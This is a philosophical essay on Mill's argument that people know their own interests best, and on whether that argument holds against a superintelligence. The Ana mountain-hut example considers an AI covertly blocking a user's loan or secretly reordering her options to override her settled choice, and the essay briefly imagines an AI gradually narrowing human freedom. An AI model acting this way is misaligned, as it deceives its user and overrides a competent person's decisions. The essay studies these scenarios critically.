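# The epistemic argument against paternalism when the paternalist is a superintelligence

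## Paternalism, interests and the assumed superintelligence

Paternalism is interference with a person's choice, without that person's consent, for that person's own good. Governments practise it when they make motorcyclists wear helmets or workers pay into a pension, and so do doctors who keep a grim diagnosis from a patient. In the encyclopedia article *Paternalism*, Suber (1999) writes that paternalism is controversial because it combines a benevolent end with coercive means, and adds that paternalists assume they can decide more wisely than the people they interfere with.

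The best-known version of the epistemic argument against paternalism is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which argues that adults know their own interests better, and care about them more, than other people or the state do. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task, might be able to predict the course of a person's life more accurately than that person can. No one has built such a system, but the problem already appears in the literature on present-day AI. In *Liberal AI* (2026), Cass Sunstein treats Mill's case for free choice as resting on knowledge, and argues that AI "Choice Engines" could correct people's ignorance and biases while leaving them free to choose. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI designed to support human flourishing, lists as an open question when a system may constrain or redirect what a user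 says they want for the sake of their longer-term good.

### What counts as paternalism

Gerald Dworkin, an American philosopher, sets out three conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One party acts paternalistically towards another when

- the act, or the failure to act, interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy;
- the other has not consented to it;
- the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the other's welfare, or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

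Dworkin finds interference the hardest of the three to pin down. Threats and physical force plainly qualify, and he also counts lying and withholding information that a person has a right to. This is broader than the definition in his 1971 essay *Paternalism*, which referred to the person "being coerced". Some cases are borderline. In one, a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it on the child's behalf. The child had no legal claim to the money, and Dworkin sees no interference with the child's liberty. He leaves open the case of a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a husband she fears may kill himself.

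Acting without someone's consent is also different from acting against their refusal. A person who does not know that anyone is interfering has neither agreed nor refused, so the no-consent condition still holds. The case is different when the person consented beforehand. Odysseus knows what the Sirens' song will do to him, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas. When they obey, they are acting on his own instructions.

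Real laws seldom satisfy the strict condition about motive cleanly. Rhode Island's Supreme Court, for example, upheld a helmet law because injured riders might become a cost to the public, which is a reason about other people. To exclude such reasons, the philosophical argument concentrates on self-regarding choices, which directly affect the chooser, and others only with their consent.

None of this makes paternalism wrong by definition. Dworkin prefers a neutral definition, so that two people can agree that a helmet law is paternalistic and still argue about whether it is a good law.

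### Hard and soft, means and ends

Soft paternalism permits interference only where the person may not be choosing knowingly and voluntarily. Mill's example is a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. If he can't be warned, a soft paternalist will hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him go on if he knows and still wants to. Hard paternalism allows interference, at least sometimes, even with a person who knows about the damage and has decided to cross. Only the hard kind causes much disagreement. Thaddeus Pope, in *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, a law-review article on defining paternalism, calls the soft kind "morally uncontroversial".

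A separate distinction is between interfering with the means a person uses to pursue their goals, which Dworkin calls weak paternalism, and rejecting the goals themselves, which he calls strong paternalism. A seat belt law is weak paternalism toward a driver who cares more about safety than convenience, whereas a helmet law is strong paternalism toward a motorcyclist who really does prefer the wind in his hair to the extra safety. Pope uses "strong" and "weak" as synonyms for "hard" and "soft", so the terms can mean different things in different authors' work.

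The two distinctions are independent. Suppose a driver knows the accident figures, cares about safety, and leaves his seat belt off out of laziness. Forcing him to wear it interferes only with his means, but it is still hard paternalism because he knows what he is doing. Both distinctions also blur in practice, and Sunstein, in *Behavioral economics and paternalism*, calls each "important but troubled". Part of the trouble is that one goal usually serves another. A person may want to live by the sea as an end in itself, as a means to a calm old age, or both, without having sorted out which. Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, suggests asking instead whether the person's judgment is mistaken by a standard within their own evaluative outlook or only by one brought in from outside. That test matters a good deal if a person's own point of view helps make up their interests.

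A nudge falls between advice and compulsion. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler use the term for arranging choices so that people predictably choose differently, without removing any option or much changing what it costs. Enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out is a nudge. Thaler and Sunstein call their programme libertarian paternalism, though Dworkin doubts that "paternalism" is the right word, since a warning label on a cigarette packet does not interfere with anyone's liberty. He is more concerned about nudges that people do not notice. In one experiment, researchers hung a painting of a pair of eyes above an office coffee machine, and workers paid for their coffee more often. Most of those questioned had either not noticed the picture or not connected it with paying. Dworkin suggests that a hidden nudge limits a person's autonomy when the person, on learning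 of it, would reject its influence and stop acting on it. Not all nudges depend on being hidden. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default option kept its effect after the researchers told people why they had set it.

Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, distinguishes three camps. Coercive paternalists think the evidence of human error justifies mandates and bans, libertarian paternalists think it justifies nudges, and antipaternalists would at most teach people to choose better. He argues that, on welfare grounds, nudges tend to be better than mandates when people differ from one another, but that the case for mandates is stronger when all or most people make mistakes. This reasoning would be less secure for a superintelligence, which could treat each person separately instead of setting one rule for everybody.

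### What a person's interests are

A paternalist claims to serve a person's interests, also called their good or well-being, meaning whatever makes that person's life go better for them. Philosophers usually divide theories of interests into three kinds, as *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit 1984) does. On hedonist theories, the best life for someone is the one with the best balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. On desire theories, it is the life that best fulfils the person's desires. On objective list theories, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. Against hedonism, Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give its user a lifetime of delightful experiences, such as that of writing a great novel, with none of it really happening. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more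 than how life feels. A standard objection to desire theories uses John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who understands all her options and wants above everything to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Desire theories seem to imply that this would be the best life for her. Critics call objective list theories elitist because they imply that something can benefit people who neither enjoy it nor want it.

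Which theory is right affects what a predictive system would have to predict. If hedonism is right, it would have to forecast how the person will feel. If a desire theory is right, it would have to know what the person wants over a whole life, including wants that will change. If an objective-list theory is right, it could predict every feeling and desire and still be wrong about the person's good, because its list might leave something out. None of the three theories determines who may interfere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* notes that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications by itself, since one can believe that opera is good for people who hate it and also believe that nobody may ever make them go.

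### What the thought experiment assumes about the AI

The phrase "a superintelligence that knows what is best for you" combines three assumptions. The first, about knowledge, is that the system predicts a person's feelings, choices and regrets better than the person does. The second, about benevolence, is that it aims at that person's good, not at its own goals or those of the company that runs it. The third, about power, is that it can act on its conclusions as well as state them, for example by controlling a sale or a bank loan.

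A superintelligence would not necessarily be benevolent. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of objections to worries about AI, describes the hope that a very intelligent machine would be kind, since humans seem to have grown gentler as their cultures advanced. The paper rejects this inference by citing Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A superintelligence could also have little power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses superintelligent systems as advisers, and an adviser can be brilliant but able only to send messages. Power could also come gradually. *On visions of a good future for humanity*, an essay on life under a superintelligence, suggests that an AI might at first leave people free in matters of little importance to it, then narrow that freedom too slowly for anyone to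 notice.

The knowledge assumption also needs care, because predicting that someone will feel regret is different from knowing how much that regret counts against the other things in their life. How much it counts depends on which theory of interests is true. A system could be superhuman at forecasting and no better than a thoughtful person at weighing what it forecasts.

Most disputes about paternalism by a superintelligence depend on which of three assumptions people accept: that the system knows more than the chooser, that it really cares about the chooser's good, and that it has the means to act. A critic who doubts that any machine can see five years into someone's life rejects the first. A critic who suspects the operator of steering people towards whatever earns it money rejects the second, and proof that the forecasts are accurate will not reassure that critic and, if anything, will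 deepen the suspicion. Someone else may accept that the system knows more and means well, but object to its having any control over other people's bank loans. The epistemic argument faces its hardest test when all three assumptions hold.

### Ana and the mountain hut

In one example, Ana, a competent 50-year-old, plans to leave a secure job, buy a mountain hut with her own money and run it. The choice is self-regarding. The system estimates a 90% probability that she will regret the move within five years. It has told her so, and she still wants to go.

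Ana is a competent adult, so on Mill's view the burden of proof falls on whoever would interfere with her. The system has told her the forecast, so she is unlike the man at the damaged bridge. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), a study of when people intervene in one another's choices, takes from Mill the rule that liberty is generally best for people unless they know too little about the consequences of their actions, and Ana now knows the most important predicted consequence. A soft paternalist might still ask whether she has taken it in, because people often accept a probability but assume it doesn't apply to them. If she has done that, there is a case for explaining the forecast better. If she has understood it and still prefers the hut, stopping her would be hard paternalism.

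The 90% forecast is less informative than it seems. If the system is well calibrated, about ten of every hundred people in Ana's position would be glad they went, and the system cannot pick them out, or it would have given them a lower figure. The forecast also gives no figure for the regret she would feel at 55 if she had stayed. Regret also changes with time. *Anti-Anti-Anti-Paternalism* (2007), a law-journal essay, reports research in which people who had favoured the present over the future regretted it at first, but after enough time had passed, those who had made the prudent choice were the ones with regrets. A forecast for year five therefore does not show how Ana would feel in year twenty. Whether the risk of regret is a mistake about means or about ends depends on what she wants the hut for. If she wants contentment, she may have picked a poor way to get it. If she wants to have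 run a mountain hut, regret would be a drawback, but she would still have achieved her aim.

The system has three options. It could advise her again, which interferes with nothing if the advice is honest. Telling her 99% to frighten her would be a paternalistic lie, which Dworkin counts as wrong unless stronger reasons outweigh the wrong. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* contrasts sycophantic systems, which confirm what the user already thinks, with disagreeable ones, which press the user to reconsider. A disagreeable adviser might bring up the hut every morning until Ana was too tired to argue.

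It could instead change what it offers her. It might put a one-season lease at the top of her search results and the sale further down, or arrange for her employer to propose a sabbatical. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a critical reply to Sunstein, imagines a similar system that knows what people will regret and steers their career moves while leaving all their options available. Sunstein thinks such a system can respect autonomy because people remain free to choose otherwise, but the Cosmos Institute thinks that keeping the options open is not enough. Much depends on whether Ana knows why the lease came first. A labelled suggestion is close to advice. An unexplained reordering designed to turn her from her settled choice is a form of override, which means stopping, replacing or secretly redirecting a competent person's settled choice.

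Or the system could secretly block the purchase. The bank declines the loan, or the seller takes another offer, and Ana puts it down to bad luck. This meets all of Dworkin's conditions, including the one about consent, since she has agreed to nothing and an interference she doesn't know about is still an interference. Ana never asked the system to keep her in her job whatever she might say later. If she had done so at 45, the case would be different, like that of Odysseus, who told his crew to keep him tied to the mast.

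## Mill's argument that people know and care about their own interests best

In *On Liberty*, Mill says society may use force or the pressure of public opinion against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. The adult's own good is not a sufficient reason. Scholars call this the liberty principle or the harm principle. Under this principle, a friend who thinks Ana's mountain hut is a mistake may argue and plead with her or warn her, but may not stop her.

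Mill was a utilitarian, so he judged rules by their effect on human happiness, and in *On Liberty* he declines to rely on any idea of abstract right independent of utility. He therefore needs to show that people's lives go better when others cannot overrule them, even though some will choose badly. A large part of his answer, given in chapter IV, is that people know and care about their own interests best. An earlier version of the argument appears in a chapter on the limits of government in his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848).

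### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises:

1. The knowledge premise: a competent adult has far better means than anyone else of knowing their own feelings and circumstances.
2. The care premise: a competent adult cares more about their own well-being than anyone else does.
3. The general-presumptions premise: when society overrules someone's judgment about their own life, it relies on general presumptions about what is good for people. These may be false, and even true ones may not fit the individual.
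4. The bridging claim: authority over a matter should go to the most competent party available.

The conclusion is that people should have authority over their own self-regarding choices. Mill states the first three premises in a single passage, but not the bridging claim, which readers have reconstructed from his other political writings.

Mill's knowledge premise covers only a person's own feelings and circumstances. In *Principles* he says of a person's wants and tastes that "there is no appeal from the person who feels them". He does not suppose that patients understand lungs better than doctors do. He thinks other people may offer facts and advice, and may even press them on someone who has not asked.

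Mill's argument relies on people's care for their own interests in two ways. First, people work harder to get a decision right when they have to live with it. In *Principles*, Mill argues that a government's access to information and ability to hire the best talent do not make up for its weaker interest in the result. Second, people who decide for others may follow their own preferences instead of serving those others' interests. In *On Liberty*, he complains that the public mostly consults its own tastes when it judges other people's private conduct. His examples include the Puritans of New England, who tried to put down music, dancing and the theatre, and Spain, where the law allowed only Roman Catholic public worship. He makes an exception for "strong personal attachment", so a devoted husband or an old friend might care about Ana nearly as much as she does.

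Mill worries about general presumptions because a law or custom has to treat people as members of a class. Even if most people who give up a secure job at fifty regret it, an official who applied this to a particular person could be wrong about them. Mill writes that such presumptions are "as likely as not" to be misapplied, but he gives no evidence for this, and it is best read as a guess. He also thinks that most people judge their own interests better than a public official could, even when the official is advising on their particular case.

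Mill draws from this what he calls the strongest argument against public interference with purely personal conduct, which is that when the public interferes, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place. He accepts that some interference would do good.

### Better than whom?

These premises require only that people be better at running their own lives than whoever might take over, not that they be good at it. Suppose Ana picks the better option in six out of ten big decisions about her own life, and a government department would pick it in five. She is a mediocre judge, but handing her decisions to the department would still leave her worse off. If the alternative is instead a system that would pick the better option nine times out of ten, the same reasoning favours the system. Ana's judgment has not changed, but the competence gap, meaning the difference between how well the chooser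 and the would-be paternalist would decide the matter, now favours the paternalist.

Mill was comparing a person's judgment with that of other humans: the majority, the legislature, the official and the neighbour. His premise that nobody else could match a person's knowledge of their own feelings is false for a superintelligence with the knowledge that the thought experiment assumes. The general-presumptions premise no longer applies in the same way, because the system would draw on detailed information about Ana herself. Whether the care premise holds depends on the system's aims. If the system is also benevolent, the bridging claim gives it authority, and anyone who kept that claim would have a reason to let the system override Ana. Critics, however, doubt that being the better judge gives anyone a right to decide.

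One sentence in chapter IV is hard to fit into this scheme. Mill says that whatever errors a person commits against advice are far outweighed by the evil of letting others constrain him to what they think is his good. A meddler who made better decisions would remove this evil if it consists only of meddlers' bad decisions, but not if being constrained is bad in itself. The two main recent readings of Mill disagree about much the same question.

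### Turner: competence behind the ban, development behind liberty

Mill forbids all paternalism towards competent adults, which is odd for a utilitarian. He says elsewhere that every rule of conduct needs exceptions, and a single case in which force would make someone happier seems to be a reason for one. Scholars now call this the absolutism problem. Dworkin (1971) concluded that utilitarian argument can support only a presumption against paternalism. Arneson, in *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980), defended the absolute ban against Dworkin and against Joel Feinberg, who accepted soft paternalism.

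Piers Norris Turner (2020), in *The Arguments of On Liberty*, looks for the solution in Mill's writing on government, especially *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). Mill thought good institutions should improve the people who live under them and make the best use of the knowledge and virtue those people already have. Turner calls these the educative and organisational aims. To serve the organisational aim, Mill repeatedly gives each decision to whoever is most competent to make it, where competence means both knowing the subject and being disposed to aim at the right result. He wanted a small expert commission to draft laws once Parliament had decided they were needed. He also proposed extra votes for educated people, though not enough to let them outvote a majority.

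Turner reads the liberty principle as another of these allocations. Competent adults' knowledge of their own good and care for it make them, in advance and in every case, the party most likely to decide well about it. They will sometimes be wrong, but it would never make sense to replace the better judge with a worse one, so the ban has no exceptions. Mill's wider defence of liberty is that free discussion and a variety of ways of life help people and societies to improve, and Turner thinks these benefits support only a presumption against interference.

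His evidence includes two cases in which Mill defends an equally absolute rule on grounds of competence. The first is local government. Mill accepted that central authorities were likely to have more ability and to know more about governing in general, but he thought purely local business should go to local bodies because central authorities lacked detailed knowledge of local people and things. The second is foreign intervention. As a candidate for Parliament in 1865, Mill wrote to James Beal that one civilised country should not interfere in another's internal affairs because, "even with the best intentions", it has no chance of understanding them properly. He allowed an exception where a foreign power was already holding the country in subjection.

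In the letter, Mill rules out a well-meaning outsider because of ignorance alone. In the case of local government, he rules out a more able outsider for not knowing the details. A superintelligence that knew little about Ana would be in the central government's position. One that also knew the details of her life would have the knowledge both outsiders lacked, so neither case would count against it.

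In an 1832 newspaper piece, Mill opposed making parliamentary candidates pledge in advance how they would vote. He thought voters should choose the wisest representatives they could find and then let them use their judgment. "There may be a wiser government in the moon, perhaps," he conceded, but he asked how anyone was to get at it. His objection was that such wisdom was out of reach, and a superintelligence would put it within reach. Yet the remark gives a defender of override only limited support. Mill was writing about public business, and, as Turner stresses, he insisted that the people keep ultimate control and be able to turn their rulers out, whereas Ana could not vote out a system that was secretly blocking her loan.

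On Turner's reading, Mill's absolute ban on paternalism depends on his claim about competence. Turner thinks Mill could accept, given modern psychology and behavioural economics, that this claim fails, and could drop the absolute ban without weakening his educative arguments. These include the argument from individuality in chapter III, which does not depend on who knows best.

The same division appears in *Principles*, where Mill comes closest to imagining a superintelligent ruler. He supposes a government that contains all the most eminent intellect and talent in the nation. Even then, he says, people should conduct much of their own business, because doing so is part of their practical education. He does not claim here that they know better than the government. He thought it extremely dangerous for intelligence to be developed inside a governing body and stunted outside it, and compared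 the result to a shepherd's government of sheep, without the shepherd's strong interest in the flock.

### Riley: a right to choose badly

*Resolving Mill's Absolutism Problem* (Riley, 2024) agrees that Mill's ban on paternalism is absolute but denies that competence explains it. Mill says plainly, without the evidence of behavioural psychology, that adults can behave like fools and show depraved tastes in matters that concern only themselves. Riley concludes that Mill knew other people are sometimes, perhaps often, better judges of a person's good, and forbade them to interfere anyway. Riley also notes that Turner's earlier paper, *The absolutism problem in On Liberty*, conceded that it should have been clear to Mill that ordinary adults are not always the best judges of their own good.

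Riley rests the case against paternalism on a right rather than on competence. Within the self-regarding sphere, people may choose by their own standards even when a better result was possible, and others have a duty not to force that better result on them. Riley relies mainly on Mill's remark that, for someone with tolerable common sense and experience, their own way of laying out their life is best "because it is his own mode", whether or not it is the best in itself.

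To make this fit utilitarianism, Riley relies on a distinction in Mill's *System of Logic*. The name of a regiment applies only to the soldiers together, while "soldier" applies to each of them. Riley takes "general happiness" to work like "soldier", so it increases only when someone's happiness rises and nobody's falls. He counts the liberty of choosing as part of the outcome, along with its effects. He also attributes to Mill the view that the pleasure attached to the moral sentiment of justice is infinitely superior to any conflicting pleasure, which makes the right absolute.

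If Riley is correct, a superintelligence changes nothing, because the ban never depended on Ana being the better judge. But his reading requires the claim about infinitely superior pleasure, which many utilitarians would not accept. Mill's remarks about fools don't settle the matter either, since a fool can still be a better judge of his own life than a legislature is. Turner's reading better explains why chapter IV dwells on knowledge and care, but it implies that Mill thought the chooser is always the better judge. That is hard to believe even when the rival judge is human, given what Mill says about strong personal attachment. A wife who has watched her husband fail at three businesses may well be a better judge of the fourth than he is.

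### What the exceptions imply

Mill's exceptions are the closest he comes to a view about large gaps in competence, though Antal Szerletics warns in *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalism and mental capacity* that Mill may have had no single consistent position on paternalism.

Mill thinks others may hold back a man who does not know that the bridge he is about to cross is unsafe, because the man does not want to fall into the river. But when harm is only a danger and not a certainty, Mill thinks only the person can judge whether the motive is worth the risk, so others may warn him but not stop him. Ana has been warned of a 90% chance of regret, which is still only a danger, so by this rule others may not stop her. Mill says less about certain harm that a person knows about and accepts, and a superintelligence might be able to forecast harm with near certainty. His stated reason for seizing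 the man would not justify stopping someone who accepts the harm, because it depends on the man not wanting to fall.

He treats poisons similarly. The state may make sellers label them, since a buyer cannot wish not to know that a substance is dangerous. But he rejects requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would make poisons expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses. He would have experts inform buyers but not approve every sale.

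Mill says that the foundation of his rule against interference breaks down entirely for children and the insane. Such a person is "not the best judge of the matter, nor a competent judge at all". These are two separate reasons, and they have different implications for adults once a superintelligence exists. If children lose authority over their own affairs because someone else judges better, every adult loses it too when a superintelligence judges better. If children lose it because they fall below a minimum standard of competence, competent adults keep it, since they understand their options as well as they did before the superintelligence was built. Mill had no need to choose between these reasons, because nobody stood as far above a competent adult as an adult stands above a five-year-old.

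In the same section, Mill objects to factory laws that grouped women with children. He says women are as capable as men of managing their own concerns, and that only their unjust social position prevents them from doing so. When the law gives a wife's earnings to her husband, it partly causes her apparent helplessness. A system that made people's decisions for a generation could likewise leave them unable to decide for themselves, and its operators could then cite that inability as a reason to keep the system.

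The exception for societies that Mill called backward is the most disturbing, and the most favourable to a paternalist. Mill, who worked for the East India Company for 35 years, wrote that despotism is a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aims at their improvement and achieves it, which lets a supposedly superior judge rule whole populations of adults. The exception ends once people can improve through discussion and persuasion. By that standard Ana is free, however large the gap between her and the system, because it can give her reasons and she can weigh them. But the ruler decides whether the subjects have reached the standard. Mill is also less confident in chapter IV, where he says he knows of no right that one community has to force another to be civilised. Although he strongly disapproved of Mormon polygamy, he would send missionaries rather than use force.

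Mill admits most clearly in discussing education that a better-informed party may be a better judge of ends as well as means. He says that uncultivated people cannot judge the value of cultivation, and that those who most need to become wiser usually have the least desire to. He therefore thinks a government may offer better schooling than people would demand, and may require parents to have their children taught the basics. But it must not compel or bribe anyone to use its own schools, or hold a monopoly, since even superior teachers would not know everything that all other teachers collectively know. This reasoning would allow a superintelligence to offer advice generously, provided that rival advisers could keep operating.

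Irrevocable contracts come closest to Ana's situation. Mill trusts people's judgment when it draws on present personal experience, and trusts it much less when they decide once and for all about a distant future. That weakens the knowledge premise just where a forecasting system would be strongest, since Ana has never run a mountain hut and is guessing what she will be like at 55. But Mill's remedy is to let people change their minds. He would have the law refuse to enforce such contracts, or release people from them, and he mentions marriage as the most important example. Ana can change her mind by selling the hut. By the same reasoning, the law should be very wary of a contract in which she signed over all her future decisions to the system.

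In the extreme case of a contract to become a slave, Mill would refuse enforcement because he thought a person cannot use freedom to give freedom up. Szerletics treats this as a puzzle for anyone who sees Mill as a consistent opponent of hard paternalism. Some commentators argue that no one could rationally agree to slavery, which would make the interference soft paternalism.

### The behavioural critics and the knowledge problem

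In *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that Mill credited ordinary people with the psychology of a settled middle-aged man who knows what he wants and resists outside influence. Hart thought many people choose hastily, under pressure or in pursuit of passing desires, and he defended some paternalistic laws, such as controls on the sale of drugs.

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Sarah Conly cites psychological evidence that people make systematic errors when they judge risks and weigh the future. She argues that the state may sometimes force people to do what serves goals they already have, and she would ban cigarettes on this ground. In his review of the book, excerpted in Hot Air's *It's for your own good!* (2013), Sunstein grants that Mill's claim has a good deal of intuitive appeal but treats its truth as largely an empirical question.

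This evidence shows that the knowledge premise cannot mean that people judge their own interests well. It does less to undermine the claim Mill needs, that people judge their own interests better than officials would, because evidence that smokers make mistakes is not evidence that officials would make fewer. The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman make this argument in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009) and in their later book *Escaping Paternalism*. They extend Friedrich Hayek's argument against central planning, that the knowledge a planner needs is scattered among millions of people.

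To set a biscuit tax that properly corrects for impatience, an official would need to know how impatient each person is and how many biscuits they would eat if they were patient. Some people already protect themselves by keeping no biscuits in the house, and the tax would reduce their consumption too much. Others eat less because they exaggerate the danger of gaining weight, which partly offsets their impatience. Most of these difficulties come from the limits of human officials, as the table shows.

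| What the paternalist must deal with | A human official | A superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| The size of a person's error | Relies on averages from experiments on other people | Could estimate it from that person's own behaviour |
| What the person already does about it | Rarely sees it, because it happens in private | Could see it, at the price of close surveillance |
| Errors that offset one another | Cannot follow the combinations | Could probably calculate them |
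| Differences between people | Sets one tax or rule for everyone | Could treat each person separately |
| The paternalist's own errors and interests | Has the same biases, and lobbyists to please | Might avoid the biases, but its aims depend on its makers |
| What the person truly wants | Has no agreed way to find out | May find that there is no single answer |

The point in the last row does not depend on the official being human. A paternalist who corrects impatience has to assume that the patient wish is the real one and the wish for a biscuit is a mistake. Rizzo and Whitman deny that anyone has shown this. Ana may want security when she pays her bills and adventure when she looks at the mountains, and she may have no settled ranking of the two for better prediction to uncover.

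Part of Mill's own version of the knowledge problem also applies to a superintelligence. In *Principles* he argues that a government wiser than any single citizen would still be inferior to all the citizens taken together, because it would replace their many different attempts with one method. A superintelligence would surpass any single person by definition, and might surpass everyone combined, but steering everybody's choices would still narrow the range of attempts. Its forecasts would suffer too, because if it blocked every purchase that it gave a 90% chance of regret, neither it nor anyone else could find out whether that figure was right.

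## How well people know themselves and how well machines predict them

Mill's knowledge premise is a claim that evidence can test. Psychologists have spent decades studying how well people know themselves, and computer scientists now test how well a machine can stand in for a particular person. Their results can look contradictory, partly because there are three different things that someone might know about Ana:

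- what she will choose, such as whether she will buy the hut;
- how she will feel afterwards, such as whether she will be content there at 55;
- what is good for her.

Knowing one of these does not mean knowing the others. Ana's brother may be certain that she will buy the hut but have no idea whether she will like living there. A system might forecast her moods there hour by hour, but that would not settle whether a cheerful life at the hut is better for her than a duller one near her friends.

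Economists make a similar distinction between decision utility, the value a person's choices reveal, and experience utility, how the results feel. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) discusses both in connection with soft paternalism, since anyone who wants to correct mistaken choices needs a measure of benefit other than the choices themselves.

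Researchers can check a predicted choice against what the person does, and a predicted feeling against what the person reports at the time. They cannot check a prediction about what is good for a person in the same way, because theories of well-being differ on what that is. They use stand-ins instead, such as ratings of life satisfaction, so almost all the evidence concerns choices and feelings.

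### Forecasting one's own feelings

Psychologists call the prediction of one's own future feelings affective forecasting. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) reports six studies of it. People overestimated how long their feelings would last after the end of a romance, a failure to get tenure, an election defeat, an unflattering personality report, an account of a child's death and a rejection by an employer. Gilbert and his co-authors think the mind has something like an immune system against distress. People find consolations and explanations for what went wrong, generally without noticing, so they leave this out of their forecasts.

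Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe a wider tendency, the impact bias, to overestimate both how strong a future feeling will be and how long it will last. Someone who expects too much pleasure from a new car may spend money that would have done them more good elsewhere. One cause is focalism, thinking only about the event itself. Football fans who imagine their team winning a big game forget about their deadlines at work, and Ana may likewise picture the view from the hut and forget the accounts. The same bias affects forecasts of regret, because a relative who imagines the hut failing will tend to leave out everything else that would be going on in Ana's life.

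*Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) compared the moods of healthy people and people on dialysis for kidney failure. Participants reported their mood at moments during their ordinary days instead of recalling it later, a method called ecological momentary assessment. The study found no evidence that the patients were less happy than the healthy people. Healthy people failed to anticipate this when they forecast their own mood on dialysis. The patients made a similar mistake. According to a British Psychological Society summary of the study, they predicted that their mood would be much better if they had never had a kidney illness.

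This result counts against the knowledge premise in one way and supports it in another. It shows that people forecast their feelings poorly when they have to imagine a different life, as Ana must with the hut. Even the patients, who knew what dialysis was like, misjudged the alternative. But an official who has never been on dialysis and makes decisions for people who are is in the same position as the healthy people in the study, and would probably think the patients more miserable than they are. The patients are better judges of how dialysis feels now, as Mill would expect.

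Finding no evidence of a difference doesn't show that there is none. The reports are also hard to interpret, because a patient who has lowered their standards may call a day "good" that they would once have called mediocre. *Are they really that happy?* (Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2008) describes this as a lingering concern about research on adaptation, because that research usually relies on self-reports. Asking patients about their mood in the moment avoids errors of memory but not this problem.

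*Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* recounts a challenge to the impact bias itself. Levine and her colleagues blame much of the bias on the questionnaires. Suppose a researcher asks a voter how she will feel if her candidate loses, and she answers with the loss in mind. If the researcher asks her a month later how she feels in general, she answers about her whole life, and the gap between the two answers looks like a forecasting error. Levine's group argues that people predict their reactions to the event itself accurately. Wilson and Gilbert have replied, and the dispute remains open.

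The published record may also exaggerate how badly people predict their own feelings. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* reports that 66% of the articles in two meta-analyses focused on inaccuracy, with words such as "error", "bias" and "failure" in their titles. Yet some studies find that people underestimate their future feelings, and others find that they forecast them accurately. In *Using emotion to guide decisions*, people forecast the intensity of an emotion better than its frequency or duration. In one of its studies, medical students ranked the hospital programmes where they hoped to train, and those who had forecast the intensity of their feelings more accurately were more satisfied with their programmes several months later. This is only an association, but the students' decision resembles Ana's because it concerns where to live and work for years.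 If the pattern holds for her, she is probably right that she will love the hut, but her forecast of how long that will last is less reliable.

### What other people see better

Studies of personality test whether friends and strangers sometimes know a person better than the person does. They measure traits and abilities, which bear most closely on what someone will do. In 2010 the psychologist Simine Vazire proposed the self-other knowledge asymmetry model, which predicts that people judge their own traits better than others do when the traits are hard to see from outside, as anxiety often is. Others should be better at judging traits that are easy to see and carry praise or blame, because vanity or insecurity distorts people's views of themselves. In her study, 165 participants rated themselves, and four friends and up to four strangers rated each of them. Vazire compared these ratings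 with the participants' results on a set of behavioural tests. Participants were the most accurate judges of their own neuroticism, friends were the most accurate judges of their intellect, and everyone judged extraversion about equally well.

Vazire has since lost confidence in this evidence. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney et al., 2021) collected 13 statements in which psychologists explained why they no longer trusted one of their own findings. Vazire wrote that she had run many more analyses than she reported and had chosen the results that made the contrast between self and others most striking. She had come up with the explanation about visible and praiseworthy traits after seeing the results. Other publications had cited her original paper 740 times by April 2019. Her statement removes much of the study's support for the model, though the model might still be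 true.

Other researchers have since tested the idea on abilities, where test scores provide a firmer standard for judging accuracy. They sort abilities into those known to both the self and others, to others only, to the self only, or to nobody. *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity* takes these categories from an older scheme called the Johari window. *Believing in one's abilities* summarises a series of these studies, in which friends and peers often judged a person's verbal intelligence better than the person did. Both sides had some insight into numerical intelligence and creativity. People knew more than others did about their own interpersonal abilities and about how well they understood their own feelings and motives (intrapersonal abilities). In a few cases neither side had any insight.

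*This Examined Life* (Tenney, Vazire and Mehl, 2013) compared people's beliefs about their typical behaviour with unobtrusive audio recordings of their daily lives. People whose beliefs matched the recordings more closely had better relationships, as judged by those who knew them. Self-knowledge, measured this way, therefore varies from person to person, whereas Mill assumes that every competent adult has an advantage over everyone else in knowing themselves.

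A friend who has seen Ana lose receipts for twenty years may know better than she does that she'll be a bad bookkeeper. That is useful evidence about whether the hut will make money, but much weaker evidence about whether she will mind being poor, which is closer to what people seem to know best about themselves.

### From Facebook Likes to simulated people

In 2015 Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell compared how accurately people and a computer model judge personality. Volunteers filled in a personality questionnaire, and the model estimated their answers from the pages they had "liked" on Facebook. The model's estimates correlated with the volunteers' own scores at 0.56, against 0.49 for the judgments of friends and relatives. With about 300 Likes, the model did as well as an average spouse. Because the test measured accuracy against the volunteers' own answers, it could not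 show that the model was more accurate than the volunteers themselves. But the researchers also compared how well each set of scores predicted outcomes such as drug use and health, and the model's scores predicted some of these better than the volunteers' own scores did.

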